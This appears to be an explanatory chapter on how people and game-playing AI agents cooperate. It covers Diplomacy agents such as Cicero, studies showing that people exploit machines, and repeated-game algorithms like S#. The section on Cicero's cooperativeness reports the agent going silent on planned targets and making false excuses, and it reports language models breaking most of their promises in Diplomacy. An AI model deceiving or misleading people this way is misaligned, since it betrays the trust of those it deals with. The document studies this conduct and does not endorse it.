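Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. "No-press" means that players cannot talk and have to signal through their moves. The team first tried a version with only two countries, France and Austria, which is an ordinary zero-sum game. DORA played 26 games against top players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It took 87 per cent of the points, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. (Its strategy was still only an approximate equilibrium. An agent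 trained for no other purpose than to beat DORA won about 90 per cent of the time.)

For the seven-player game, the 2021 tests used programs built from human games as stand-ins for people. One DORA among six copies of such a program, SearchBot, scored 11 per cent, which is below average. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. DORA could play well, but only among copies of itself. Even when the team trained a second DORA from a different random start, each version scored only between 3 and 8 per cent among six copies of the other.

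Clashing conventions explain part of this. A supporting order has to match the attack exactly, so two willing allies who expect different attacks achieve nothing. The 2022 study then tested DORA in games with people, and their comments suggest that there was another problem too.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 games in that study, with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and each of four agents played 50 games. The players knew that an agent was present but not which country it was playing.

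| Agent | How the researchers trained it | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation of human players | 23% | 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, held loosely to human play | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, held more closely to human play | 27% | 1 |

The standard errors are three or four points, so chance could easily explain the order of the top three agents, but less easily DORA's distance from them.

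Three expert players also reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. One thought DORA didn't allow for vindictiveness and played as if people would always make the strongest move. Another noticed that it attacked too many neighbours at once without accounting for them turning against it. Copies of DORA don't take offence, so an agent that has played only against copies cannot learn how an offended person will act.

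The experts' complaints about the other agents resemble the two failures in the Chicken problem. One wrote that BRBot almost always gave another player the upper hand when it tried to work with them. BRBot had learned to play against imitations of humans that never changed their behaviour in response to its own. Diplodocus-High had the opposite fault and kept proposing the same alliance to a player who had already declined it. Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn, and one expert thought its reasons for switching were predictable enough to exploit. These are impressions, and the experts disagreed sharply. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, while another called it very weak.

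#### Holding the search to human play

Diplodocus differs from DORA mainly in how it searches for a move. Jacob and colleagues introduced the underlying method, called piKL, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). It starts with a model that imitates recorded human games. This supplies an anchor policy τ, which gives the probability that a person would choose each action in a given position. The search then assumes that each player picks a policy π to maximise

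*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

Here *u* is the player's expected score, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far π strays from the anchor τ. The number λ sets how large the penalty for straying is. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*u*(*a*)/λ), so it starts from the anchor's habits and shifts toward actions with higher expected scores.

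In the truck example, suppose that drivers have yielded in 80 per cent of recorded encounters, and that a driver now faces a vehicle that always brakes, so pushing is worth 100 and yielding 70. The formula puts the chance that the driver pushes at 25 per cent when λ is 100, 83 per cent when λ is 10, and almost 100 per cent when λ is 1. A pure imitation model would predict 20 per cent, the rate in the recorded encounters, and a pure game-theoretic model would predict 100 per cent.

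In Jacob and colleagues' tests on no-press Diplomacy, a small λ raised the agent's score by about 5 per cent over unanchored search and improved its predictions of human moves by about 6 per cent. Getting both is unusual, since one might expect more humanlike play to be weaker. Diplodocus also assumes that people vary, so it models the other players with a range of λ values. It chooses its own moves with a very low λ, so human habits affect its predictions of others more than its own play.

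Diplodocus could be startling to play against. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that it habitually built fleets at the start when playing Germany. Fleets cannot defend Germany's western border, so the opening depends on France leaving it alone. Most people playing France did, because they saw no threat in German fleets. By committing to an opening that gave up the means to attack France, the agent reassured France and made an alliance more attractive. Zijlstra thinks experienced players might raise their average by copying the opening, but he won't play it in full because he hates the thought of throwing away a good game.

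#### Cicero

The full game includes private conversation. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Cicero, Meta's agent for playing it. They trained a language model on 40,408 human games with dialogue, containing almost 13 million messages, and combined it with a planner based on piKL. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do, and chooses Cicero's moves. The language model then writes messages that fit those moves, and filters discard messages that make no sense or would reveal too much.

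Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns, against 82 people who had not been told they were facing a machine. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The planner also gave Cicero some protection against exploitation. In one test position Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England. When England simply agreed, the planner estimated an 85 per cent chance that England would retreat, and Cicero began moving its armies off the coast. In another version, England agreed on condition that France also abandon Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulled back its fleet but left its armies in place, because withdrawing them would have made it too vulnerable. Cicero considered both what people who write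 such messages usually do and what England would gain by going back on its word, without labelling the offer honest or dishonest.

#### How cooperative Cicero was

Winning doesn't show that an agent cooperates well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 further games of Diplomacy in which the human players knew that some opponents were copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them, though it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if it were only as skilled as the humans. Whichever country it played, it also finished with more centres on average than the human players.

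The players entered their intended orders before each round of talks, which let the researchers see when a message had changed somebody's mind. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero. In another 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Most of Cicero's strength evidently came from its moves.

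Cicero was also more reliable than people by the researchers' automatic measure. It broke commitments to people in 0.76 per cent of its messages, against 1.5 per cent for people writing to each other. These rates are rough, because about half of the cases the detector flags are false alarms. They also miss the way Cicero usually let people down. Zijlstra recalls that once it had decided to attack someone, it generally stopped writing to them, because its filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its plan. On the next turn it would often apologise for having missed the other player's message, and the excuse worked surprisingly well as long as it wasn't repeated. Players marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from people, and they may have been responding to something that a count of broken promises leaves out.

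People in turn lied more to Cicero than to each other. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both figures by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7 and 0.6 per cent, but people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. As a share of the messages each kind of partner received, the lies come to about 5.3 and 2.0 per cent. The gap is then smaller but still wide, and Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute it to a belief that Cicero doesn't hold grudges.

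Cicero's engineering has since been superseded. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any general-purpose language model play the full game without special training, and even small models could finish a game. The models broke between 60 and 78 per cent of their promises to support a partner or join an attack, though they kept promises of neutrality more often. All the players in those games were models, so the evidence on what happens when people can respond comes from the older tournaments. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) has since begun comparing the tactics that models and people use in conversation, where earlier work mostly compared final results.

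### What a model of a person has to contain

Researchers who work on Diplomacy avoid the large problem of working out what each player wants, because the rules state it. An agent can take the score as each player's objective and learn the rest from records of play. There is no scoring rule for the driver on the other side of the truck, and an agent can't tell why drivers yield just by knowing how often they do.

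Some drivers may care what happens to the other party. Suppose a driver values each point the vehicle's passenger gets at 0.6 of a point of her own. If the vehicle yields, pushing past it is worth 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 112 to her, and yielding as well is worth 70 + 0.6 × 70 = 112. Above that weight, she does better by yielding too, so mutual yielding is stable on her side. A vehicle that treated her as an ordinary Chicken player would guard against a push she had no reason to make.

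Other drivers care about how the outcome compares with what they think is fair. Accepting 20 while the vehicle takes 100 leaves a gap of 80. If each point of that gap bothers a driver as much as losing a quarter of a point, giving way is worth 20 − (80 × 0.25) = 0 to him, the same as a standoff. If it bothers him more than that, he prefers the standoff, and a vehicle committed to pushing will end up in one. DORA failed to allow for this vindictiveness. Drivers who want fairness may also disagree about what is fair, which Baumann counts among the main obstacles to cooperation. One driver may think it fair to take turns, and another that whoever reached the truck first should go first.

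The model also needs to include the person's opinion of the machine, because in Chicken that opinion determines whether pushing looks worthwhile. Two drivers with the same payoffs and history can do opposite things because one has heard that self-driving vehicles always stop. Records of people interacting with each other don't contain that opinion. Cicero learned from games between humans, and when players later knew it was playing, they lied to it more than twice as often as to each other.

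People's opinion of a machine also changes with everything it does, so a planner that considers only the present encounter can go wrong. Cicero's planner considered how a message would affect the current turn's moves, but not how it would affect the relationship over the rest of the game. A vehicle that brakes for a pushy commuter this morning saves its passenger 20 points, but makes the commuter more likely to push tomorrow.

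## Whether people exploit machines they expect to cooperate

People lied more to Cicero than to each other, but a game of Diplomacy is too long and complex for researchers to tell why. Players may have lied to protect themselves from a program they distrusted, or because they saw it as a safe target. Economists and psychologists study the same question in much shorter, simpler games, where people often cooperate less with a machine than they would with a person. Researchers call this difference the machine penalty.

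### Distrust and exploitation

People may defect against a machine because they distrust it and expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to exploit it. We often can't tell which from a player's choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so either motive leads to defection.

In their 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues therefore asked participants to predict the other player's choice as well as make their own. If distrust causes the machine penalty, participants should predict less cooperation from machines than from people. If exploitation causes it, they should predict about the same amount from both, and the penalty should appear among those who expect their partner to cooperate.

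The two causes call for opposite remedies. A better reputation for giving way would help an automated vehicle that people distrust, but it would make things worse for one that people exploit because they already expect it to give way.

### Nine experiments in the United States

Karpus and colleagues recruited 1,975 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one game once and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent. For each game, the researchers recorded how often people cooperated with each other and programmed a very simple agent to cooperate at the same rate, so anyone who expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person was right.

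Besides the three games described earlier, they used the Trust game, in which the players move in turn. The first player can either stop, which gives each player 30 points, or continue. If the first player continues, the second chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. At two cents a point, a second player who defects makes an extra 60 cents and costs her partner $1.40.

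| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In every row, chance could explain the difference between the two expectations. The largest gap in behaviour is among second players in the Trust game, who knew before choosing that their partner had taken a risk on them. Three in four repaid a person, but only one in three repaid an AI.

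In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, players had to choose without knowing the other's choice, and the gap was smaller. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among players who expected their partner to cooperate, 71 per cent cooperated with a person and 54 per cent with an AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73 and 57 per cent. Distrust is an especially poor explanation for the result in Chicken. A player who expects the other to push should yield, so people who distrusted machines would have cooperated with them more.

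The evidence from these two games is weaker than it looks, though. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a drop in cooperation with AI, and got *p*-values of 0.028 and 0.025. A two-sided test would double these, putting both just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The Trust result is well below that threshold with either test.

In the Stag Hunt, people who distrust their partner have a reason to defect, but no one gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. A general distrust of machines should therefore clearly reduce cooperation with an AI in this game, but 80 per cent of people cooperated with the AI, not significantly fewer than the 86 per cent who cooperated with a person. First players in the Trust game also had no chance to exploit anyone, and they took the risk with an AI as often as with a person.

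Players may still have distrusted the AI slightly in the Stag Hunt. Among those who expected cooperation, 98 per cent cooperated with a person and 91 per cent with an AI, a difference that passes the one-sided test. Karpus and colleagues found that these players were less confident in their predictions about the AI. With about 100 people in each group, chance could easily explain why the gap was 6 points in the Stag Hunt and 13 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The evidence is firmer that the Stag Hunt gap was smaller than the 41-point gap in the second player's choice in the Trust game.

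In 2020 the team repeated the Trust game and Chicken with 636 people and new descriptions of the AI. They told half the participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Second players in the Trust game again exploited the AI. In Chicken, more people cooperated than before. The team attributes this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being generally more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic.

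#### The Reciprocity game

A first player who continues in the Trust game may be acting selfishly, because she earns 70 instead of 30 if the second player repays her. The second player might therefore feel that she deserves no thanks. Karpus and colleagues designed their last experiment, the Reciprocity game, to remove that excuse for not repaying her.

Player one decides whether to start the game. Player two can then stop or continue. Continuing is risky and cannot earn her more than stopping would. If she continues, player one either splits four stars equally or takes them all. Each star is worth 50 cents. A player one who takes all four has relied on player two's kindness without returning it.

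Most people started the game, 86 per cent of those paired with a person and 91 per cent of those paired with an AI. Among those who reached the last choice, 43 per cent of the 49 paired with a person split the stars, compared with 22 per cent of the 51 paired with an AI. These groups are small. The two players get four stars between them whatever player one does, so splitting the stars means giving up a dollar to give the partner a dollar. Caring a little about the partner's earnings is not enough reason to do this. Those who split the stars must have cared about fairness or about returning a favour, and a smaller share of people split them when the favour came from a machine.

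### Guilt, and a comparison with Japan

After the game, participants rated six feelings about the result from 0 to 6. The clearest difference was that people who had taken all four stars felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI. *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had already put forward this idea.

If a lack of guilt explains exploitation, people who feel guilty about mistreating machines should exploit them less. Karpus and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in which 600 people in Japan played the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, using a translation of the original instructions. They compared the results with the earlier data from 604 Americans.

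In the Trust game, second players in Japan repaid 66 per cent of people and 56 per cent of AI agents, while those in the United States repaid 75 per cent of people and 34 per cent of AI agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41 per cent of Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 42 per cent with an AI. Greater trust does not explain the better treatment of AI agents in Japan, where 70 per cent of second players expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 83 per cent in the United States.

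Japanese participants rated their guilt at 2.5 on average after exploiting an AI, and about the same after exploiting a person. Americans did not feel very guilty in either case, averaging 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a person.

The difference in guilt among Americans may be larger than these averages suggest, because the averages include only people who exploited their partner. In the Trust game, two-thirds of American second players who faced an AI exploited it, but only a quarter of those who faced a person did so. That quarter presumably had fewer scruples than average, yet exploiters of people still reported more guilt than exploiters of AIs. However, participants rated their feelings after they had chosen and seen the result, so the ratings can't show that expecting to feel guilty would have stopped anyone. Karpus and colleagues describe the link between guilt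 and behaviour as only a correlation.

The Japanese results don't rule out that people there exploit machines. Among second players in the Trust game and players who expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, taken together, 69 per cent cooperated with a person and 61 per cent with an AI. This difference was not significant, but the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The evidence is better that the machine penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, a difference that is significant in the Trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

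The American data also come from 2019 and the Japanese data from mid-2021, after the start of the pandemic, which the team had already used to explain a rise in cooperation. The timing probably doesn't explain the Trust result, because Americans were still exploiting the AI in that game in 2020. Comparing two countries also can't isolate the cause of the difference. Karpus and colleagues mention several possibilities, including beliefs about whether robots have feelings, concern for one's reputation, and a readiness to imagine a person who benefits from the machine.

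### Studies that find no penalty in one-shot games

*Exploiting the machine*, a working paper from Universitat Jaume I in Spain by Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), did not find the same penalty in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In their laboratory experiment, an artificial agent played as a person would and acted on a person's behalf. People who played once were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with another person, but in games with a fixed number of rounds they were less likely to cooperate with the agent. The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs, and they conclude that people who expect cooperation are more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a person, even though the agent acts on a person's behalf.

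In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the United Kingdom play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times, with a different partner each time. Labels described each partner as a person or a bot, and in eight rounds also as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. People cooperated with 50.7 per cent of partners labelled as people and 47.8 per cent of those labelled as bots, which is not a significant difference.

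The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has produced a penalty of 13 points in the United States and no significant penalty in Japan, Spain or the United Kingdom. The American result is barely significant on a one-sided test, so chance may explain part of the difference. A large penalty is not a safe assumption in this game.

However, the overall rate of cooperation can hide exploitation. Of the defections against supposed humans in Bazazi and colleagues' study, 29.9 per cent came from people who expected cooperation, compared with 41.1 per cent of defections against bots. As shares of all choices, this gives:

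| Choice and expectation | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 51% | 48% |
| Defected, expecting defection | 35% | 31% |
| Defected, expecting cooperation | 15% | 21% |

People exploited bots about 7 points more than they exploited humans, but they defected out of distrust about 4 points less with bots, so most of the difference in exploitation does not show up in total defection. If people exploit machines more than they exploit other people but also trust them slightly more, the two tendencies can cancel out. The same could be true of the one-shot games in Spain.

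This argument depends on participants reporting their expectations honestly. Someone who has decided to defect against a person has a reason to say "I thought they would do the same", and may feel less need for an excuse when the partner is a bot. Such excuses could produce the pattern in the table without any real difference in expectations. In the 2021 experiments, it made no difference whether people predicted before or after choosing, which is some evidence against this explanation. The Trust and Reciprocity results don't depend on predictions.

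Bazazi and colleagues' design may also have narrowed the gap. All the partners, including those labelled human, were simulated and chose at random. A participant who met ten of them in quick succession could well have suspected that none was human. Bazazi and colleagues suggest instead that the gender labels made the bots seem more human, but they didn't test this explanation.

People cooperated most with partners labelled female (59 per cent) and least with those labelled male (40 per cent), whether the partner was human or AI. Almost half of the defections against female partners were exploitative, compared with 18 per cent of those against male partners, whom people mostly distrusted. When human and AI partners had the same gender label, cooperation differed significantly only for female partners, at 62 per cent with humans and 55 per cent with AI. Giving a machine a female name or voice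 to make people more cooperative may therefore also lead more people to exploit it.

### Why repetition might bring the penalty back

Oddly, the Spanish participants cooperated equally with people and machines in single games but not in repeated ones, perhaps because people exploit machines mainly when they are sure the machine will cooperate. Second players in the Trust game knew that their partner had already cooperated, and the American penalty was three times as large there as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a repeated game, a player who has seen the partner cooperate for several rounds is nearly as sure. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

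A machine might also provoke defection in a repeated game by playing differently from a person. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, ruled this out by telling some participants that the other three players in their group were machines, when everyone was human. Each group played 20 rounds. In each round, players could put tokens into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the four. Each token therefore returned only 0.4 of a token to the player who contributed it, but 1.6 to the group as a whole.

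Believing they were with three machines was enough to make people contribute less, by an average of 2.4 to 4.0 tokens a round (95 per cent confidence interval). But when Makovi and colleagues said that only one or two of the others were machines, people contributed as much as they did in groups they thought were entirely human. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) similarly concludes that behaviour rather than identity drives cooperation in mixed groups. Perhaps one other person in the group is enough to make people feel that free-riding hurts somebody.

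The penalty also varies with what the machine does. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that people's cooperation in an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the opponent's type and strategy. Conversation can remove the penalty, as it did for the "fair" agents that exchanged promises with people in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024).

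### Guilt, sacrifice and the missing victim

Even if exploitation explains much of the penalty, it is unclear why people are more willing to exploit machines than other people. The Stag Hunt results are evidence against a simple wish to beat machines. Karpus and colleagues also doubt that people treat machines as they treat strangers from another group. People cooperate less with such strangers because they expect less cooperation from them, but participants expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a person.

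Americans exploit cooperative machines partly because they feel less guilty about it than about exploiting people. Karpus and colleagues suggest that this may be because people don't see a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice. A person who cooperates has chosen not to be selfish, and their partner may feel obliged to make a similar sacrifice. A machine that cooperates may seem to be only following its program, so people may feel they owe it nothing, however much it helped them.

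A simpler explanation is that exploiting a machine harms nobody. In the main 2021 experiments, the researchers didn't tell participants what would happen to the AI's points. This is common practice. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, 2023) reviewed the instructions for 160 experiments with machine players and found that 132 gave no information about the machine's earnings.

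They then ran an experiment to measure how much this matters. In each of 30 rounds, 899 Americans chose between two divisions of money, one better for themselves and the other more generous. Some simply decided, while others responded to a partner who had either chosen a fixed division or left the decision to them. The researchers varied who the partner was and who would receive the partner's money.

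| Partner | Who receives the partner's money | How often people chose the generous division |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants received no information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine "keeps" it | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Generosity fell by about 20 points when the partner changed from a person to a machine whose earnings went to nobody. Paying the machine's earnings to another participant reversed almost three-quarters of that fall, and people also reciprocated more. The machine sacrificed no more when a person received its earnings, so its lack of sacrifice can't be the main reason for the fall. The fact that no person lost money explains more of it.

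A gap of about 6 points remained between how participants treated a person and how they treated a machine that earned money for another participant. Someone who cared only about the people affected would have treated both the same. Von Schenk and colleagues had suspected that placing a machine between participants would make the recipient seem more distant. Whatever the reason, the remaining gap fits the Spanish finding that people exploit an agent even when it acts for someone.

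### Whether exploiting a machine is reasonable

It is hard to see what is wrong with taking advantage of a machine if nobody receives its points. In the Trust game, people earn 70 points in total if the second player cooperates with such a machine, and 100 if that player defects. Even an unselfish participant who wanted only to increase people's total earnings should therefore defect. Karpus and colleagues accept that defecting may often be rational when the machine cannot feel anything. It need not be a moral failing, but it still counts as exploitation in the sense used here because the player defects against a known cooperator.

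In that case, we need to explain why 34 per cent of people cooperated with the AI. Some may have imagined a person behind it, and others may have wanted to do the decent thing out of habit. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people still cared somewhat about increasing the total payoff when no human would benefit. They also found that 3 to 5 per cent chose the generous division when it benefited nobody and didn't increase the total, probably because they were confused or wanted to look good to the experimenter.

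The argument for exploiting machines fails if a person receives the machine's earnings. By cooperating, a second player gives up 30 points and her partner gains 70, so cooperation is the better choice if she values each of her partner's points at more than 3/7, or about 0.43, of one of her own. Giving no weight to a machine's points is defensible when nobody receives them. But if they go to a person, she has no good reason to give them less weight than she would if that person were playing.

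Outside the laboratory, when a machine loses, a person nearly always loses too, as with the automated vehicle at the broken-down truck. Karpus and colleagues note that their own experiment differed in this respect, because the AI's points benefited no one. But telling people that an AI is acting for someone may not make them treat it as they would treat a person. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that people show less trust, fairness and cooperation when they know an AI is deciding for somebody else.

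People who don't know who benefits from a machine's actions tend to assume whatever suits them. In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, participants with no information about who received the machine's earnings were about as ungenerous as those who knew that the machine kept the money. The researchers conclude from survey answers that people form self-serving beliefs about where a machine's earnings go. Similarly, a driver who wants to push past an empty automated vehicle can assume that nobody is waiting for it.

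## How a machine can keep a person cooperating over repeated encounters

An automated vehicle that meets the same driver every morning can base its behavior on what the driver did the day before. This gives the driver a selfish reason to cooperate, even if they feel no guilt about exploiting a machine and don't know who receives the machine's earnings.

### How likely the next meeting has to be

Game theorists use the name *grim trigger* for the strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then never again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier (70 each for mutual cooperation, 30 each for mutual defection, 100 and 0 if only one defects), it can sustain cooperation once the chance of another round reaches about 0.43. That figure comes from comparing two totals. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that another follows. A person who always cooperates with a machine that plays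 grim trigger can expect

70 + 70δ + 70δ² + … = 70 / (1 − δ)

A person who defects gets 100 once and 30 in every later round:

100 + 30δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 70 ≥ 100(1 − δ) + 30δ, which means

δ ≥ (100 − 70) / (100 − 30) ≈ 0.43

The person doesn't benefit from waiting a few rounds before defecting, because they then face the same comparison. But cooperation lasts only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, both have reason to defect in that round, because nobody can punish them afterward. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore can't secure cooperation in the last one, so both have reason to defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

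*Tit-for-tat*, which is more forgiving than grim trigger, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A person who defects once and then cooperates again gets 100 and 0 instead of 70 and 70, so they gain 30 points now and lose 70 in the next round, if there is one. The threshold is again 0.43. After a single slip, grim trigger leaves both players with 30 points a round for good, whereas tit-for-tat cooperates again as soon as the other player has. However, two tit-for-tat players can get stuck punishing each other in turn, which gives each an average of 50 points a round.

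If a machine cooperates whatever the person does, the person gains 30 points by defecting in every round. This is true however likely another round is, so there is no threshold probability above which the person does better by cooperating.

Even when δ is above 0.43, fear remains a reason to defect, because the partner may be a constant defector. Blonski and colleagues therefore tested a stricter threshold that accounts for this risk. It equals the sum of greed and fear, divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. Here it is (30 + 30) / 100 = 0.6. When δ is 0.6, a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect can expect 110 points from either strategy.

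In their experiment, 1,847 people each played ten repeated games, with payoffs that put the two thresholds at 0.375 and 0.583. Some played with other people. Others played with a program that imitated those people's choices, or with one that had learned to earn as much as it could against the imitator. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. The table gives the share of people who cooperated in the opening round, excluding each person's first three games.

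| Chance of another round | With a person | With the imitator | With the profit-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

People cooperated more with every kind of partner when another round was more likely, but they still cooperated less with machines than with people. Even when a machine imitated human play closely, people cooperated with it 11 to 23 points less than with other people.

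The profit-maximiser never opened with cooperation at the two lower values and always did at 0.85. At 0.85, people earned about 87 points a round playing it, while the program earned 56. To produce a gap that large, people must have defected against a cooperating program in at least roughly a quarter of the rounds. Like Cicero, the program had learned from how people treat each other rather than how they treat machines.

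### What people play and what algorithms learn

People and learning algorithms often don't both settle on a strategy like tit-for-tat, which might have let them cooperate without further help. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people playing people with algorithms playing algorithms in twelve versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which differed in the rewards for cooperation and the chance of another round. The algorithms used Q-learning, a basic kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. In the main set-up, they remembered only the previous round and practised with one partner for up to a billion rounds.

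People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, significantly so in eight. In one version, people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms 0.35 per cent. Algorithms that explored more during training did slightly better than people, but only in the two or so versions where cooperation was easiest to sustain.

People and algorithms also used different strategies. Where cooperation was well rewarded and another round was very likely, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of people's play. Algorithms more often learned *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the last round. Many learned a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two copies of it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and it is easy to exploit. With the payoffs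 used here, a person who always defected against it would average 65 points a round, while the strategy would average 15.

These strategies partly reflect how the algorithms trained. When the researchers had the algorithms change partners within groups of ten, the strange strategy disappeared and grim trigger became the usual way to cooperate. Cooperation also became rarer, staying below 10 per cent in ten of the twelve versions.

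Kasberger and colleagues did not pair people with algorithms, but the strategies' definitions are enough to show how cooperation in such a pair could break down. Suppose a person plays tit-for-tat, a machine plays win-stay, lose-shift, and the person defects once by mistake. In the next round, the machine defects while the person cooperates. Both then defect. In the round after that, the machine cooperates while the person, still copying its last move, defects. These are the same moves as in the round with the mistake, so the cycle repeats every three rounds, and each player averages 43 points a round instead of 70. Two machines playing win-stay, lose-shift would return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

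### How S# chooses a strategy

A machine that meets all sorts of people therefore needs more than one fixed strategy. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across the 144 two-player games mentioned earlier, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift and a generous form of tit-for-tat did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not across the whole set of games. Only one algorithm, S++, was among the best on all six of the study's measures at every match length.

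With people, however, S++ achieved mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People playing each other did poorly too, and since talking is known to help people cooperate, the researchers gave S++ a way to send and use messages. They called the result S# (pronounced "S sharp"). It works as follows:

1. Before play starts, S# uses the rules of the game to work out possible compromises, from an even split to outcomes that favour one player. It picks five and turns each into two candidate strategies. One simply plays its part in the compromise, and the other also punishes a partner who deviates. A few further candidates include a cautious strategy and a simple learner.
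2. It estimates the most that each candidate could earn and drops those that fall short of its *aspiration level*, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable.
3. If the partner has proposed a plan, it narrows the list to candidates that fit the proposal, provided any are left.
4. It chooses one of the remaining candidates, tending to stay with its present strategy while the results are good enough.
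5. It follows that strategy for several rounds.
6. It moves the aspiration level towards what it actually earned, and returns to step 2.

For example, if S# gives the old aspiration nine-tenths of the weight, a series of rounds averaging 30 points lowers the aspiration from 70 to 66. The algorithm therefore aims for a high payoff at first and accepts less only gradually.

S# also punishes a defection only until the partner's total since then is lower than it would have been if the partner had cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defector gets 100 points instead of 70. One round of punishment holds the defector to 30, for a total of 130 over two rounds instead of 140, so S# can stop there. Grim trigger would keep punishing forever, and unconditional kindness would let the defector keep the extra 30 points.

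The algorithm, S++, can still exploit its partners. In the game of Chicken, it started by trying to bully a copy of itself and switched to fair play when that failed. Against a program that always bullied, it learned to give way. It also taught one weaker learning algorithm to accept being bullied.

The machine picks its messages from a fixed list of 19, according to Crandall, Oudah and colleagues' 2017 preprint of *Cooperating with Machines*. Each message reflects what the machine's current strategy is doing. A machine using a punishing strategy might first propose that both cooperate and threaten to retaliate otherwise. Later it may praise the partner, complain, announce a punishment, gloat while carrying it out, and finally announce forgiveness. These messages matter because a person can't tell from a defection alone whether the machine is punishing them or taking advantage of them.

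Talking also creates risks. A partner who knows S#'s plans can exploit them, or can repeatedly propose cooperation and then defect. S# therefore stops talking when a partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, and it gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't follow through on them.

### How people responded to S#

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the third study, 66 people played Chicken, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a turn-taking game with each other and with the algorithm S#, without knowing which was which. When the players could send messages, mutual cooperation doubled, both between two people and between a person and S#. People rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clarity of intention and usefulness of messages, and they judged it to be human about as often as they did actual people, even though S# sent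 more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did.

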